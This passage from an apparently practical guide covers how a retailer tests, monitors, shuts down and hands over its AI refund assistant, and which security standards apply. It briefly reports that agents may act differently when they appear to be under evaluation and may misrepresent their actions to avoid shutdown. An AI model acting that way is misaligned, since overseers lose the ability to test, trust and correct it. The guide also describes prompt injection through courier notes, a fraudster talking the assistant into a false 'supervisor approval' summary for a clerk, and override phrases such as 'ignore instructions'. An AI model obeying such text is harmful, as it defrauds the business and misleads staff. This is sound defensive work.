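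If the red team tricks the assistant, adding a sentence to its instructions often blocks only one version of the trick. If the order system itself refuses change-of-mind refunds after 28 days, that blocks every version that depends on the date.

### If evaluation methods are immature

The six agencies consider it nearly impossible to reliably validate an agent's security with current methods, so an operator might reasonably question whether tests are worth paying for.

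A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If the assistant pays a forbidden refund in the sandbox, the retailer knows it has a problem, even if the testing method is immature. A pass leaves more doubt, so the retailer shouldn't use one to justify removing caps or access checks, which limit the damage even if the tests were poor.

A harder problem is that a model may behave differently during testing. The agencies explain that designers optimise agents to do well on important tests, and that agents may then adapt their behaviour when they appear to be under evaluation. If the retailer's assistant were stricter about refunds in the sandbox than with real customers, the tests would underestimate its failures.

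The retailer can make this less likely by removing obvious clues, such as customers called "Test User 7" and orders numbered 00000001. It can also compare the sandbox with real conversations. If the assistant refuses 20% of late refund requests in live use but 40% of similar ones in the sandbox, something is wrong with the tests, and the retailer shouldn't rely on the sandbox figure. This is true even if the cause is ordinary, such as real customers giving better reasons.

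The agencies also recommend testing agents with different tools and levels of autonomy, and generating several outputs for the same prompt, to reveal behaviour that a single run would miss. The results may still not hold in real use, so testing has to include the first real customers.

### Staged release

In a staged release, an operator gives the assistant more customers and more authority as evidence accumulates. The agencies call the increase in authority "graduated autonomy" and recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw an agent's access.

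The rule of three can help set the number of customers. Suppose the retailer can tolerate about five serious errors a day:

- After 300 clean trials, the failure rate may be as high as 1%, so the assistant should handle no more than 500 conversations a day.
- After 3,000 clean conversations, the rate may be 0.1%, and the assistant can handle 5,000 a day.
- After 6,000, the rate may be 0.05%, and it can handle all 10,000.

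At 500 conversations a day, the retailer could collect 3,000 in six days. A person checking them at one minute each would need 50 hours, which would cost £750 at £15 an hour. If the checker finds a serious error, the retailer should hold the number of customers steady while it looks for the cause.

Authority should rise separately, because a good record with questions is poor evidence about refunds.

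| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | Suggest replies and refunds, which a clerk sends or rejects | A second person checks a random sample of the clerks' decisions |
| Answers | Reply to general questions and read the customer's own orders | Few errors in checked conversations, and none about rights or other people's data |
| Small refunds | Pay up to £10, ten times a day | 300 refunds checked against returned parcels or other records |
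| Normal refunds | Pay up to £30, 50 times a day | Regular checks continue |

At the small-refund stage, the retailer can lose at most £100 a day, but 300 refunds take at least 30 days. A higher cap would produce evidence sooner but put more money at risk while the retailer knows least. A month without fraud doesn't rule out fraud later, since fraudsters may take longer than that to discover that the assistant pays refunds.

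### Retesting after a change

Test results apply only to the version tested. The retailer should test again after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools, however small, including when a supplier replaces the model. An instruction to "be more understanding with upset customers" may improve the assistant's tone but also make it pay more late refunds. A new tool for issuing vouchers needs a new entry in the threat model, because it gives a dishonest customer another way to get money.

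The retailer can keep a fixed set of conversations, including every past failure, and run it after each change. This set is good for catching old faults that have come back, but less good for showing whether the new version is better overall. Suppose the old version fails 2% of the time and the new one 4%. In 300 conversations with each, the retailer would expect six failures from the old version and 12 from the new. But two versions that both fail 3% of the time would differ by six or more failures nearly one time in five. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, the retailer would need about 1,100 conversations with each version.

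The retailer can match the testing to the change, since running every test after each spelling correction would be too much work. A new sentence about lampshades might need only the fixed test set. A new model needs the full set, fresh conversations, another round of red teaming and another limited release to a small share of customers.

The agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can go back to one that worked. The retailer can easily restore its own instructions and tools, but the supplier may have withdrawn the old model. If so, the retailer can disconnect the refund tool and send refund requests to clerks until the new model has passed its tests.

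## Monitoring, shutdown and handover to staff

Even thorough tests miss faults that nobody thought to look for. Once customers are using the assistant, the retailer has to notice these faults early, stop them and give customers another way to get help. The retailer first needs good records, because without them staff may never find out why the assistant sent a parcel to the wrong house.

### What to record

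In December 2025 David C advised developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add changes in identity and permissions. The conversation about moving the lamp could leave this record:

| What to record | Example | What it helps staff find out |
|---|---|---|
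| Everything the model received | The customer's messages, the help page and the courier's note | Whether outside text contained a command |
| Everything the model produced | "Your lamp will go to the new house" | What the assistant promised |
| Every tool call and its result, including refusals | Address change requested and accepted | What actually changed |
| Changes in permissions | An employee gave the assistant access to guest orders last week | Whether the assistant's access had grown |
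| Versions of the model, instructions and tools | Instructions, version 41 | Which change introduced a fault |

Saving the full input matters because, if a command in a courier's note caused the assistant to redirect a parcel, staff could not see why if the retailer had saved only the chat.

The agencies also recommend monitoring the model's internal reasoning, the working text that many models write before they answer. A company that rents its model may receive only a summary of this text, and the text doesn't always accurately describe what led to the output. Staff can use it as a clue, but the tool calls are better evidence of what happened.

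Logs of agents can become very large and repetitive, according to the agencies. A service desk can store them cheaply, since 10,000 conversations a day at 100 kilobytes each fill only one gigabyte. But reading them all at one minute per conversation would take about 167 hours, or a full working day for 22 clerks.

### Failed tool calls

An attacker usually has to refine an attack before it works. David C therefore suggests that detecting and responding to failed tool and API calls could reveal an attack early.

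A log of refused calls can reveal an attack that a log of successful calls would miss. Suppose a man tries to read other people's orders by getting the assistant to request 12 order numbers. The order system refuses all 12 because none of the orders is his, and the log records 12 refusals from one account. An honest customer might cause one or two by mistyping a number. If code alerts staff after the third refusal, they can block his account before he tries something else the next day.

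An attacker could spread attempts over many accounts, so code should count refusals across the whole service as well as for each account. Some attacks, such as falsely claiming that a lamp is broken, cause no refusals, so these counts will miss them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes related NCSC advice of 24 November 2026 on groups of AI agents that security testers built to probe websites and that criminals now use for cheap automated attacks. The NCSC recommends comprehensive logging, limits on requests per account, and error messages that reveal nothing useful to an attacker. The retailer's order system could return "order not available" both when an order doesn't exist and when it belongs to someone else, so that an attacker can't tell from the refusals which order numbers are real.

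The NCSC also recommends placing tripwires where no legitimate user would go. The retailer could add a few invented orders to its database. No customer has a reason to ask for one, so a request for one is strong evidence that somebody is guessing order numbers, although an honest customer could occasionally enter one by mistake.

### Keeping the agent away from its logs

An attacker who controls an agent could use it to delete the evidence, as the malicious insider did in the agencies' software-update scenario. The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

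At the retailer, ordinary code already passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls. The same code can write each record to a separate data store that accepts new entries but no changes. The assistant has no tool that can reach that data store.

The model's description of its actions cannot replace these records, but code can compare the two. If the assistant tells a customer that her lamp will go to the new house but the order system has recorded no address change, the retailer should receive an alert. The agencies recommend looking for such mismatches between an agent's statements and its actions.

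Even a log that nobody can alter can show the wrong person. If a thief logs in with a customer's password, the log will record everything he does under her name.

### Personal data in the logs

Full logging conflicts with data protection. UK and EU law require an organisation to collect no more personal data than it needs and to keep the data no longer than necessary. But the retailer can't know in advance which conversations it will need. If staff discover a fraud in March, the first attempts may have been in January.

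In a year, the retailer would collect 3.65 million conversations. They would contain addresses, complaints and sometimes details of an illness or a death in the family that a customer mentioned to explain a late return. The logs would also attract thieves. The group that stole Drift's tokens searched companies' support cases for passwords, which chat logs can also contain.

The law sets no general number of days, so the retailer has to choose periods that it can justify. It could, for example, keep the full text of conversations for 30 days, and the tool calls, results and version numbers for a year, with a customer number in place of a name. If a conversation leads to a dispute or an investigation, staff can keep its full text until the matter closes. The drawback is that if someone discovers after two months that a courier's note contained a command, the record will show what the assistant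 did but no longer contain the note.

Code can remove card numbers from a conversation before saving it, because they have a recognisable form. It will probably miss a password in a sentence such as "I always use my dog's name, Biscuit". The retailer should therefore let only a few employees open the full logs, and record each time they do.

Unalterable logs also make it harder to comply when customers have the right to have their data erased, as they sometimes do. The retailer could encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to erase the text. Nobody could then read the text, but the entry would stay in the log, so nobody could hide that it had existed. A member of staff should approve the destruction of a key, as with any other deletion from the logs.

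### One real alert in twelve

Since nobody can read 10,000 conversations a day, the retailer needs a detector, a program that picks out suspicious ones. Suppose 10 of the day's conversations are hostile, and the detector catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, which is about 100. Staff then receive about 109 alerts, of which nine, or about one in twelve, are real.

The detector is right about 99% of honest customers, but they outnumber attackers by 999 to one, so it wrongly flags about ten honest customers for every attacker. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

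| Assumption | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| A stricter setting flags only 0.1% of honest conversations but catches seven attacks | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| A second detector must agree, and its errors are unrelated to the first one's | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| A second detector must agree, but it repeats a fifth of the false alarms | 8 | 20 | 29% |
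| A trick spreads online and 300 conversations are hostile | 270 | 97 | 74% |

Two detectors that both read the customer's words will often misjudge the same honest message, so 29% is more realistic than 89%. Combining one detector with refused tool calls as a second signal should work better, because a customer who innocently writes "ignore my last message" is unlikely to also request other customers' orders.

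Reviewing 109 alerts a day at three minutes each takes a clerk nearly five and a half hours and costs about £82, or £9 for each attack found. That is a lot to spend on stopping one £30 refund, but it is reasonable for learning about a trick before 300 people use it.

One hostile conversation a day still gets past the detector. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations works well for measuring ordinary mistakes, but it rarely finds these attacks. A clerk who read 100 of them a day would find one missed attack about every 99 days. The retailer has to rely on its caps and access rules for attacks that nobody notices.

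### Automatic pauses

The agencies recommend monitoring that can trigger alerts or pauses. If every alert paused the whole assistant, it would stop about once every 13 minutes, nearly always for no good reason. Anyone could also pause it by typing a suspicious sentence.

A pause is a defensive action with its own risks. ITPro reports that the NCSC has outlined a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that defenders can automate the safest ones. For the retailer, the risk depends mainly on how many honest customers a false alarm would affect. Pausing automatic refunds for an hour delays about eight refund requests on average, while shutting down the assistant for an hour interrupts about 417 conversations.

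The retailer can therefore choose a response that fits the strength of the evidence:

- After a single alert from the detector, code disconnects the refund and address tools for that conversation and offers the customer a member of staff. About 100 honest customers a day get slower service.
- After a request for one of the invented orders, code disconnects all account tools for that customer until a clerk has checked.
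- If alerts rise from the usual four or five an hour to 20, code disconnects the refund tool for everyone and calls the person on duty.
- Shutting down the whole assistant is normally a person's decision. Code can do it alone after something that should be impossible, such as an automatic refund above the £30 cap.

The threshold of 20 should vary with the time of day, because a busy evening produces more false alarms than a quiet morning.

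### Four fallbacks

When something goes wrong, the retailer has more options than leaving the assistant on or shutting it down completely. The joint guidance of May 2026 recommends that agents stop and escalate when uncertain, keep working partially if some functions fail, and return to a version known to be good.

| Fallback | When it fits | At the retailer | Its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and escalate | One request is unclear or unusual | A customer reports that her lamp smells of burning, and a clerk takes over | Needs a clerk who is free |
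| Continue with fewer functions | The fault is in one tool or data source | Clerks handle refunds while the assistant still answers questions | No use if the answers themselves are wrong |
| Return to an earlier version | A recent change caused the fault | Staff restore last week's instructions | An old version may be open to the same trick |
| Shut down entirely | The fault affects everything, or nobody knows how far it reaches | The website shows a form and a phone number | Every customer loses the assistant |

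None of these measures reverses what the assistant has already done. If it has wrongly told 80 customers that they have 45 days to return a lamp, restoring the old instructions prevents further mistakes, but somebody still has to decide whether to honour the 80 promises.

Developers have to build a reduced version of the service in advance. If staff disconnect the refund tool but the operator's instructions still mention it, the model may tell customers that their refunds are on the way. The switch that disconnects the tool should also load instructions that don't mention it and that the retailer has already tested.

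Staff need to know what changed before they can choose which earlier version to restore. If somebody edited the instructions on Tuesday and the assistant began promising 45 days for returns on Wednesday, undoing that edit is the obvious first step. If the log shows no change at the retailer, the supplier may have altered the model, and the retailer could show only its approved text on returns until it finds the cause.

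### The NCSC's advice of 20 August 2026

According to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the interim advice that followed the summer's incidents is mainly for organisations whose agents work with significant autonomy. A refund assistant with four tools is a borderline case, but much of the advice suits it.

An organisation should first decide how much autonomy its agent needs and how much risk to accept, and write down "red lines" that the agent must not cross. The NCSC distinguishes three degrees of human involvement. A clerk who approves refunds above £30 is "in the loop", because the agent cannot pay them until she agrees. An employee who watches the alerts and can intervene is "on the loop". If the agent pays £20 refunds at night while nobody is watching, people are "out of the loop". For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends human oversight, named people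 responsible for the agent, and real-time monitoring.

It also recommends always running agents in a sandbox, which here means a closed environment for live work as well as for tests. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out the four levels of network access:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only destinations on an approved list.
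3. It can reach only the model's own service.
4. It has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The third level should suit the retailer's assistant, which needs no outside connection except to its model supplier. The agent that sends enquiries to couriers would need the second level.

Turner reports that organisations may want to run their first experiments during office hours, when more people can watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The retailer could let its refund tool work only from nine to five for the first month. Customers who asked for a refund at midnight would have to wait until morning, but anyone who tried a trick posted online overnight would find the tool disconnected.

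In long tasks, software often shortens the earlier text to fit what the model can read at once, which can remove an important restriction. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions, but warns against relying on prompts alone. It also encourages organisations to make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent is contacting them. If a courier received 500 pointless enquiries from the retailer's agent, it could then see from a clear label whom to call.

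### Pulling the plug

The NCSC says an organisation should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt an agent immediately. Turner explains that the organisation may have to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stopping its program.

At the retailer, somebody might stop the program at two in the morning and go back to bed. Many hosting services restart a stopped program automatically. Refunds already waiting in the payment software would still go out, and an attacker who had copied a credential could keep using it. One switch should therefore trigger several actions:

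1. The website closes the chat and shows a form and a phone number.
2. The payment software holds every automatic refund it hasn't yet sent.
3. The login system revokes the assistant's credentials.
4. The network blocks traffic between the assistant's software and the model supplier.

The switch has to work even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, so adding "stop issuing refunds" to them isn't enough. The six agencies also report that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. There is little reason to expect this from a refund assistant, but a switch outside the model would work even if it happened.

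Payment caps give staff some time to decide. If automatic refunds are limited to ten an hour and £30 each, waiting an hour costs at most £300 in false refunds. The harm from disclosing people's addresses has no similar limit, so staff should disconnect the look-up tool at once if they suspect that customers can see each other's orders.

### What has to be ready beforehand

The shutdown switch depends on credentials that the retailer can revoke within minutes and on a service that works without the model. Customers need a page for tracking orders, a form for returns and a way to reach staff, and these tend to deteriorate once most people use the chat. The retailer could turn off the assistant for 15 minutes every month, at a quiet time, and check that customers can still use all three.

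The retailer also has to decide whether to keep a second model supplier in reserve, which roughly doubles the testing. An untested reserve is worse than none, because staff would first try it during an emergency. A retailer can reasonably do without a second supplier if its customers can fill in a form instead when the model is unavailable for an afternoon. A company whose customers have no other way to report a gas leak might choose to keep one.

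The NCSC's advice of May 2026 was that an organisation should assign responsibility before connecting an agent to real systems or data, and that those responsible should be able to intervene, according to Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. The joint guidance also recommends testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from an attack on an agent. The retailer could rehearse with a simple story, in which a method for getting free refunds appears on a forum at one in the morning:

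1. The person on duty disconnects the refund tool and holds unsent refunds.
2. She saves the relevant logs and notes the current versions, before anybody edits the instructions.
3. A colleague searches the logs for similar messages and tool calls, to find every affected order.
4. Staff stop the payments they can, and contact affected customers with a text that the retailer has already approved.
5. Developers fix the payment software, test it and restore the tool with a lower cap.

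The most useful result of a shutdown rehearsal is the number of minutes between the alert and the disconnection. A rehearsal may also show that only one employee knows how to disconnect the model, so nobody can do it when she is away. If personal data has leaked, UK law normally requires the retailer to tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the leak, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

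The UK government is still working out its response to such incidents, so for now a retailer has to learn mostly from its own near misses. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, promised to develop ways to contain incidents and support the people affected. The government will also examine how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, according to Qazinform's *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*.

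### Handover as a control

Most of these plans assume that somebody can take over. Handover only limits the harm an assistant can do if it happens at the right moment, gives staff the right information and reaches a person who has time.

The retailer can let code start a handover in these cases:

- The customer presses a button marked "talk to a person", which is always visible.
- Her message contains a word such as "smoke" or "shock".
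- The search finds no suitable help page, or the order system has refused the same request twice.
- The detector has flagged the conversation.
- She disputes something the assistant did or promised earlier.

The model can hand over a conversation for reasons other than a customer's request, but it shouldn't be able to prevent a handover. A button that transfers the customer to staff is better than relying on the model to recognise "can I speak to someone?", because the model might respond with another attempt to help.

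The clerk should see the same facts and original messages as when she approves a refund. She also needs to know why the conversation was handed to her, whether the customer has logged in, and what the assistant has already done or promised. Otherwise she may send a second replacement lamp, or refuse a refund that the assistant has just offered. She should also see the list of failed tool calls, because a friendly message is more suspicious if the same conversation includes 12 refused requests for other people's orders.

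It is easy to underestimate how many staff are needed for handovers. Suppose a retailer's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, 5% of them go to a person, and each of those takes six minutes. That is 50 hours of work a day, or about seven clerks on shifts of seven and a half hours. If the assistant shuts down for a day and all 10,000 conversations go to staff, the work takes 1,000 hours, or about 133 clerks. Even if half the customers use a form or give up, the retailer would still need about 67.

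Retailers don't keep enough spare staff to take over all of the assistant's work during a shutdown, so they need forms for routine requests and an order of priority for the rest. Safety problems should come first, followed by parcels that are about to leave for the wrong address. Most refunds can wait a day. If nobody is on duty, code can book the customer a call for the morning and keep the account tools disconnected until then.

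### Two companies that reconsidered

Companies often introduce assistants partly to save on staff. The best-known reversal of such a plan is at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which used a voice bot to sort incoming calls. In July 2025 the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that it planned to replace with the bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

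On 21 August the bank reversed its decision on the 45 roles. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) quotes the bank's admission that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank also confirmed to Information Age that its decision had been incorrect. It offered staff the choice of keeping their jobs, moving to other roles or leaving voluntarily.

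The bank's reasons for reversing the job cuts are less certain. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, while staff reported rising workloads. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* claims that call volumes were rising and that managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. The union was in dispute with the bank, so it had an interest in presenting this account. But *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank conceded workloads had increased.

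Both sides could be right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total rises by 3,000. The bank's admission is good evidence that it misjudged how many staff it needed, but the public reports don't show whether the bot worked badly.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a weaker example of replacing staff with AI than people often suggest. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, which it said was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and that the company was recruiting staff so that customers could always reach a person.

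The figure of 700 was Klarna's estimate of a workload, though some retellings wrongly describe 700 dismissals followed by 700 new hires. Klarna also kept the assistant. The claims about savings and poorer quality both come from the company, but it clearly decided, after promoting the assistant heavily, that it still needed staff to support it.

Both cases suggest measuring the remaining work before deciding how many staff to keep. The retailer should count handovers, calls and repeat contacts for several months, including a busy season. Fewer chats reaching staff could mean that the assistant is solving problems, or that customers can't find the button.

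### The right to a person

In some places, customers have a legal right to human help. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A refused £25 refund will seldom be serious enough to qualify.

Spain has a much broader rule for customer service. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026). The law allows bots, but a company must provide a person whenever the customer asks for one, according to the legal publisher Tirant (2025). The law firm Monlex advises companies to let customers reach a person at any point in an exchange, including the start.

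The law covers basic services, such as water, energy, transport, post, telecoms and finance, and large companies in other fields. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* lists the thresholds as 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and a balance sheet of €43 million. If an industry has its own customer service rules, those take precedence. The law applies wherever the service desk is located, even if a third party runs it, according to Confianza Online's *Guía sobre la Ley de Servicios a la Clientela*.

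The law also limits waiting times on the telephone, but summaries of the limit differ. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) describes it as an average wait of less than three minutes, and Monlex as 95% of calls answered within three minutes. If 90 callers wait one minute and ten wait 20 minutes, the average is 2.9 minutes, which meets the first standard, but only 90% of calls are answered within three minutes, which fails the second. A company planning its staffing should aim for the stricter version unless its lawyers are sure that the other one applies.

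### An attacker who asks for a person

Handover can also help an attacker. Suppose a man wants a £480 refund for a lamp that isn't broken. The refund is above the assistant's cap, so he persuades it to write a summary for the clerk: "Identity confirmed. Photos show damage. Supervisor has agreed to a full refund." He then asks to speak to a person.

A clerk can normally tell a stranger's note from her employer's instruction, but she loses that advantage when the summary presents the stranger's words on the company's own screen and in the company's own style. Because she has the authority to approve £480, she has now become the confused deputy.

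Public reports of this exact attack are hard to find, but every part of it is familiar. Customers have talked assistants into making false statements, and fraudsters have long invented managers' approvals.

Training helps staff spot crude attempts at manipulation. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to teach staff to treat an assistant's output as untrusted and to recognise warning signs, such as requests to "ignore instructions" or "enter debug mode". But a false note such as "supervisor has agreed" looks ordinary, and a clerk with 80 conversations to get through will probably believe it.

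The retailer can protect her better by having code fill in the login status, the number of photos and any supervisor's approval, as on the screen for approving refunds. Any summary from the model should appear separately, labelled as unchecked. The payment software should apply the same rules to a refund whether the request came through the assistant or by telephone.

Clerks may also have an AI assistant that reads the customer's messages and drafts replies. If it can use the clerk's permissions, a command hidden in the chat could make it access far more than that customer's account. A model that summarises conversations for staff should therefore have no access to tools.

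An attacker could get 200 conversations handed over to staff at five in the afternoon and hope that tired clerks stop checking. Limiting the number of handovers per account slows the attack, but the retailer still has to let honest customers reach staff, especially where the law entitles them to speak to a person. The retailer can also delay large refunds until the next day without denying anyone that right.

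The invented claims that the retailer mixes into the clerks' work can include handovers with a false supervisor approval in the summary. A real approval would be in the payment system, so a clerk who finds none there knows the approval is false, however convincing the summary is.

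## Security standards and evidence of compliance

The retailer now has access rules, payment caps, tests and a shutdown switch, but an insurer, a regulator or a large business customer may want proof that they work. The retailer needs similar proof from the vendor that supplies its assistant's software. Security standards turn general advice into numbered requirements that somebody can check one at a time.

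### How advice becomes a requirement

How firmly a company can be held to the advice to give an assistant no more access than it needs depends on the kind of document that contains it. In guidance, such as the six agencies' document of May 2026, it is a recommendation that a company can follow as far as it likes. A code of practice includes it in a fixed set of rules that a company can commit to as a whole. A technical standard gives it a number and a version, so a contract can refer to it exactly. Suppose the retailer's contract requires a vendor to meet provision 5.1.2-6 of the European standard EN 304 223, which limits an AI system's permissions. A vendor that then gives the assistant needless access has broken the contract, even though the standard itself is voluntary.

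A vendor can declare that it meets a standard, but certification is stronger evidence because an independent body examines the vendor's records before issuing a certificate. Unlike standards and certification, laws bind companies that never agreed to them.

Certification does not exempt a company from the law. The British edition of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from two European standards bodies, states that compliance "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations". A certified retailer, for example, is still responsible if its AI assistant misstates the returns deadline.

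### From a British code to a European standard

The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025, after 80% of respondents to a consultation supported the plan. ETSI then turned the Code into a standard, first publishing the requirements as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. National standards bodies later approved them as a European standard, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, and ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on 8 December.

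The standard's wording hardly changed from the Code's, but its new status gave it a wider reach. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards.

EN 304 223 doesn't appear to be a "harmonised" standard under EU law. The EU recognises harmonised standards for some laws, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. Other European bodies are preparing a separate cyber security specification for the EU's AI Act.

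The ETSI standard has 13 principles, which cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, and 72 numbered provisions. Of these provisions, 49 contain the word "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. To claim that it meets the standard, a company must satisfy every requirement that applies to it, but it doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

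The choice of word makes a large difference in places:

- Operators shall log what users and the system do, but they only should analyse the logs. A company could keep logs that nobody reads and still meet the only requirement under the principle on monitoring.
- Operators shall test a system before deployment, but they only should use independent security testers.
- Developers and operators shall create and test a recovery plan, but operators only should ensure that they can restore a version known to be good.

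The standard keeps the Code's five roles, including Developers, who create or adapt a system, and System Operators, who deploy it. ETSI adds that a Developer can be a "provider" under the AI Act, and a System Operator can be a "deployer", or also a provider if it changes the system. A retailer that rewrites large parts of its vendor's product should therefore check whether it has taken on extra legal duties.

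### The chatbot in the UK's guide

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, applies the Code to four hypothetical cases. In one, an organisation builds a chatbot on a rented language model. Examples of such organisations include a large enterprise that uses its chatbot to answer common questions and automate routine customer service, and a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders.

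The guide doesn't cover how to verify that a company meets each requirement, so the last column below lists suggested records that should satisfy a sceptical outsider.

| Provision of the Code | What it requires | The guide's chatbot example | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3, audit trail | Developers document changes to models, data and prompts | Keep every version of the system prompt, and log which documents each search retrieved | For any past conversation, the instructions and help pages that the model received |
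| 2.6, permissions | Developers and operators grant only the access the system needs, and assess its risks | List all connections and permissions, and ask a security specialist what harm they could cause | The dated list, the specialist's answer, and a log of the order system refusing a request for a stranger's order |
| 2.7, outside providers | Developers and operators investigate each provider | Ask the cloud and model providers for evidence that they follow the Code | The replies, with a note of each gap and what the company did about it |
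| 3.2, unsolved threats | Developers warn operators, who warn users | Tell operators that a chatbot which summarises documents may be open to indirect prompt injection | The developer's dated warning and the notice that users saw |
| 4.1, human oversight (a "should") | Designers build in ways for people to oversee the system | Let staff cancel appointments afterwards, but make them approve personalised packages first | Payment or booking records showing that each approval came before the action |

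A large enterprise doesn't necessarily need more evidence than a small retailer, even though it has more staff and money. If the enterprise's chatbot answers only common questions, it has no customer records to expose. If the retailer's chatbot tracks orders, the retailer has to show that one customer can't see another's. This test takes little staff time or money. The retailer can open two accounts, place an order from one, ask the chatbot about that order from the other, and save the refusal.

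Both companies build their own chatbots, which makes each of them a Developer as well as a System Operator. A shop that buys a finished chatbot is in a weaker position because the vendor holds the log of prompt changes. Under the Code, Developers "may" share this log with operators, so the shop has no right to see it unless the contract grants one.

The Code's provision on unsolved threats is awkward for any assistant built on a language model, because developers may never fully fix prompt injection. Read literally, it requires every shop that uses such an assistant to warn its customers about prompt injection. The Code recommends describing such threats in detail, but explaining exactly how a courier's note reaches the model would mostly help attackers. It would be more useful to tell customers that other people's text can mislead the assistant, and that the shop never asks for a password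 or a bank transfer in the chat.

Operators must also tell users before updating a model. The retailer can't do this if its supplier replaces the model without notice, so its contract should require a fixed version or advance warning.

Sotiropoulos recommends that, besides providing an approval button for human oversight, companies regularly test whether reviewers decide correctly and design screens that discourage them from approving without checking. The scores from the retailer's invented refund claims would be good evidence of this oversight.

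### A public information service in Ireland

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) condensed the European standard into seven principles for public bodies in 2026. Its guidance, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, is advisory and mostly framed as questions, such as whether a supplier has provided independent assurance reports and whether anyone has reviewed them.

One of its two worked examples is a government department that receives several hundred thousand enquiries a year. The department builds an assistant with a public version, which answers general questions and directs people to the right process, and an internal version for caseworkers. Neither version decides whether anyone is entitled to a benefit. The department runs an open-source model on a private cloud to keep control of citizens' questions.

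The public version stays at the lowest of the four levels of authority. It uses only information the department has cleared for release, and the department keeps live case files and personal data out of both versions. Separate security zones stop an attacker who takes over the public version from reaching the knowledge base or the internal version. The department can demonstrate this separation by commissioning a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

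The retailer can't rely on separation in the same way, because its assistant has to open orders and pay refunds. The retailer needs evidence about each transaction, including whose order the assistant opened, which rule the payment software applied and who approved the refund. The department doesn't pay refunds, but it owns the whole system, so it has to keep records that a shop that rents its model can leave to the supplier. These include where the model came from, what software it depends on and how to restore it from a backup.

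The department also gathers evidence safely by having caseworkers, who can recognise a wrong answer about a benefit, try an internal version before it releases the public one. Independent testers attack the model and infrastructure, and a steering group approves each stage.

The other Irish example is an office assistant that a department buys from a vendor. The vendor agrees not to train its model on the department's documents, and staff check every month that an update hasn't reset the setting that prevents this. The retailer could make the same monthly check for any vendor promise that depends on a setting.

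### What certificates and frameworks cover

NIST's work is well known among software vendors, but much of it is voluntary guidance with no certificate. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, adapts NIST's general framework to generative AI. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, this profile, released in July 2024, helps organisations identify risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions that suit their priorities. The profile has no pass mark, so a vendor that describes its assistant as "aligned with NIST" may have adopted most of the proposed actions or very few, and the retailer should ask which ones.

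NIST is also preparing control overlays, which could be easier to check. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers computer systems in general, and an overlay selects and adapts those controls for a particular use. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with additional guidance. An overlay for customer assistants could specify which controls on logins and logs apply to the retailer's system and how to adapt them.

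NIST's control overlays for language model assistants and agents were still proposals on 20 October 2026. On that date, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that estimates whether a payment is fraudulent. NIST had aimed to publish its first draft for comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025.

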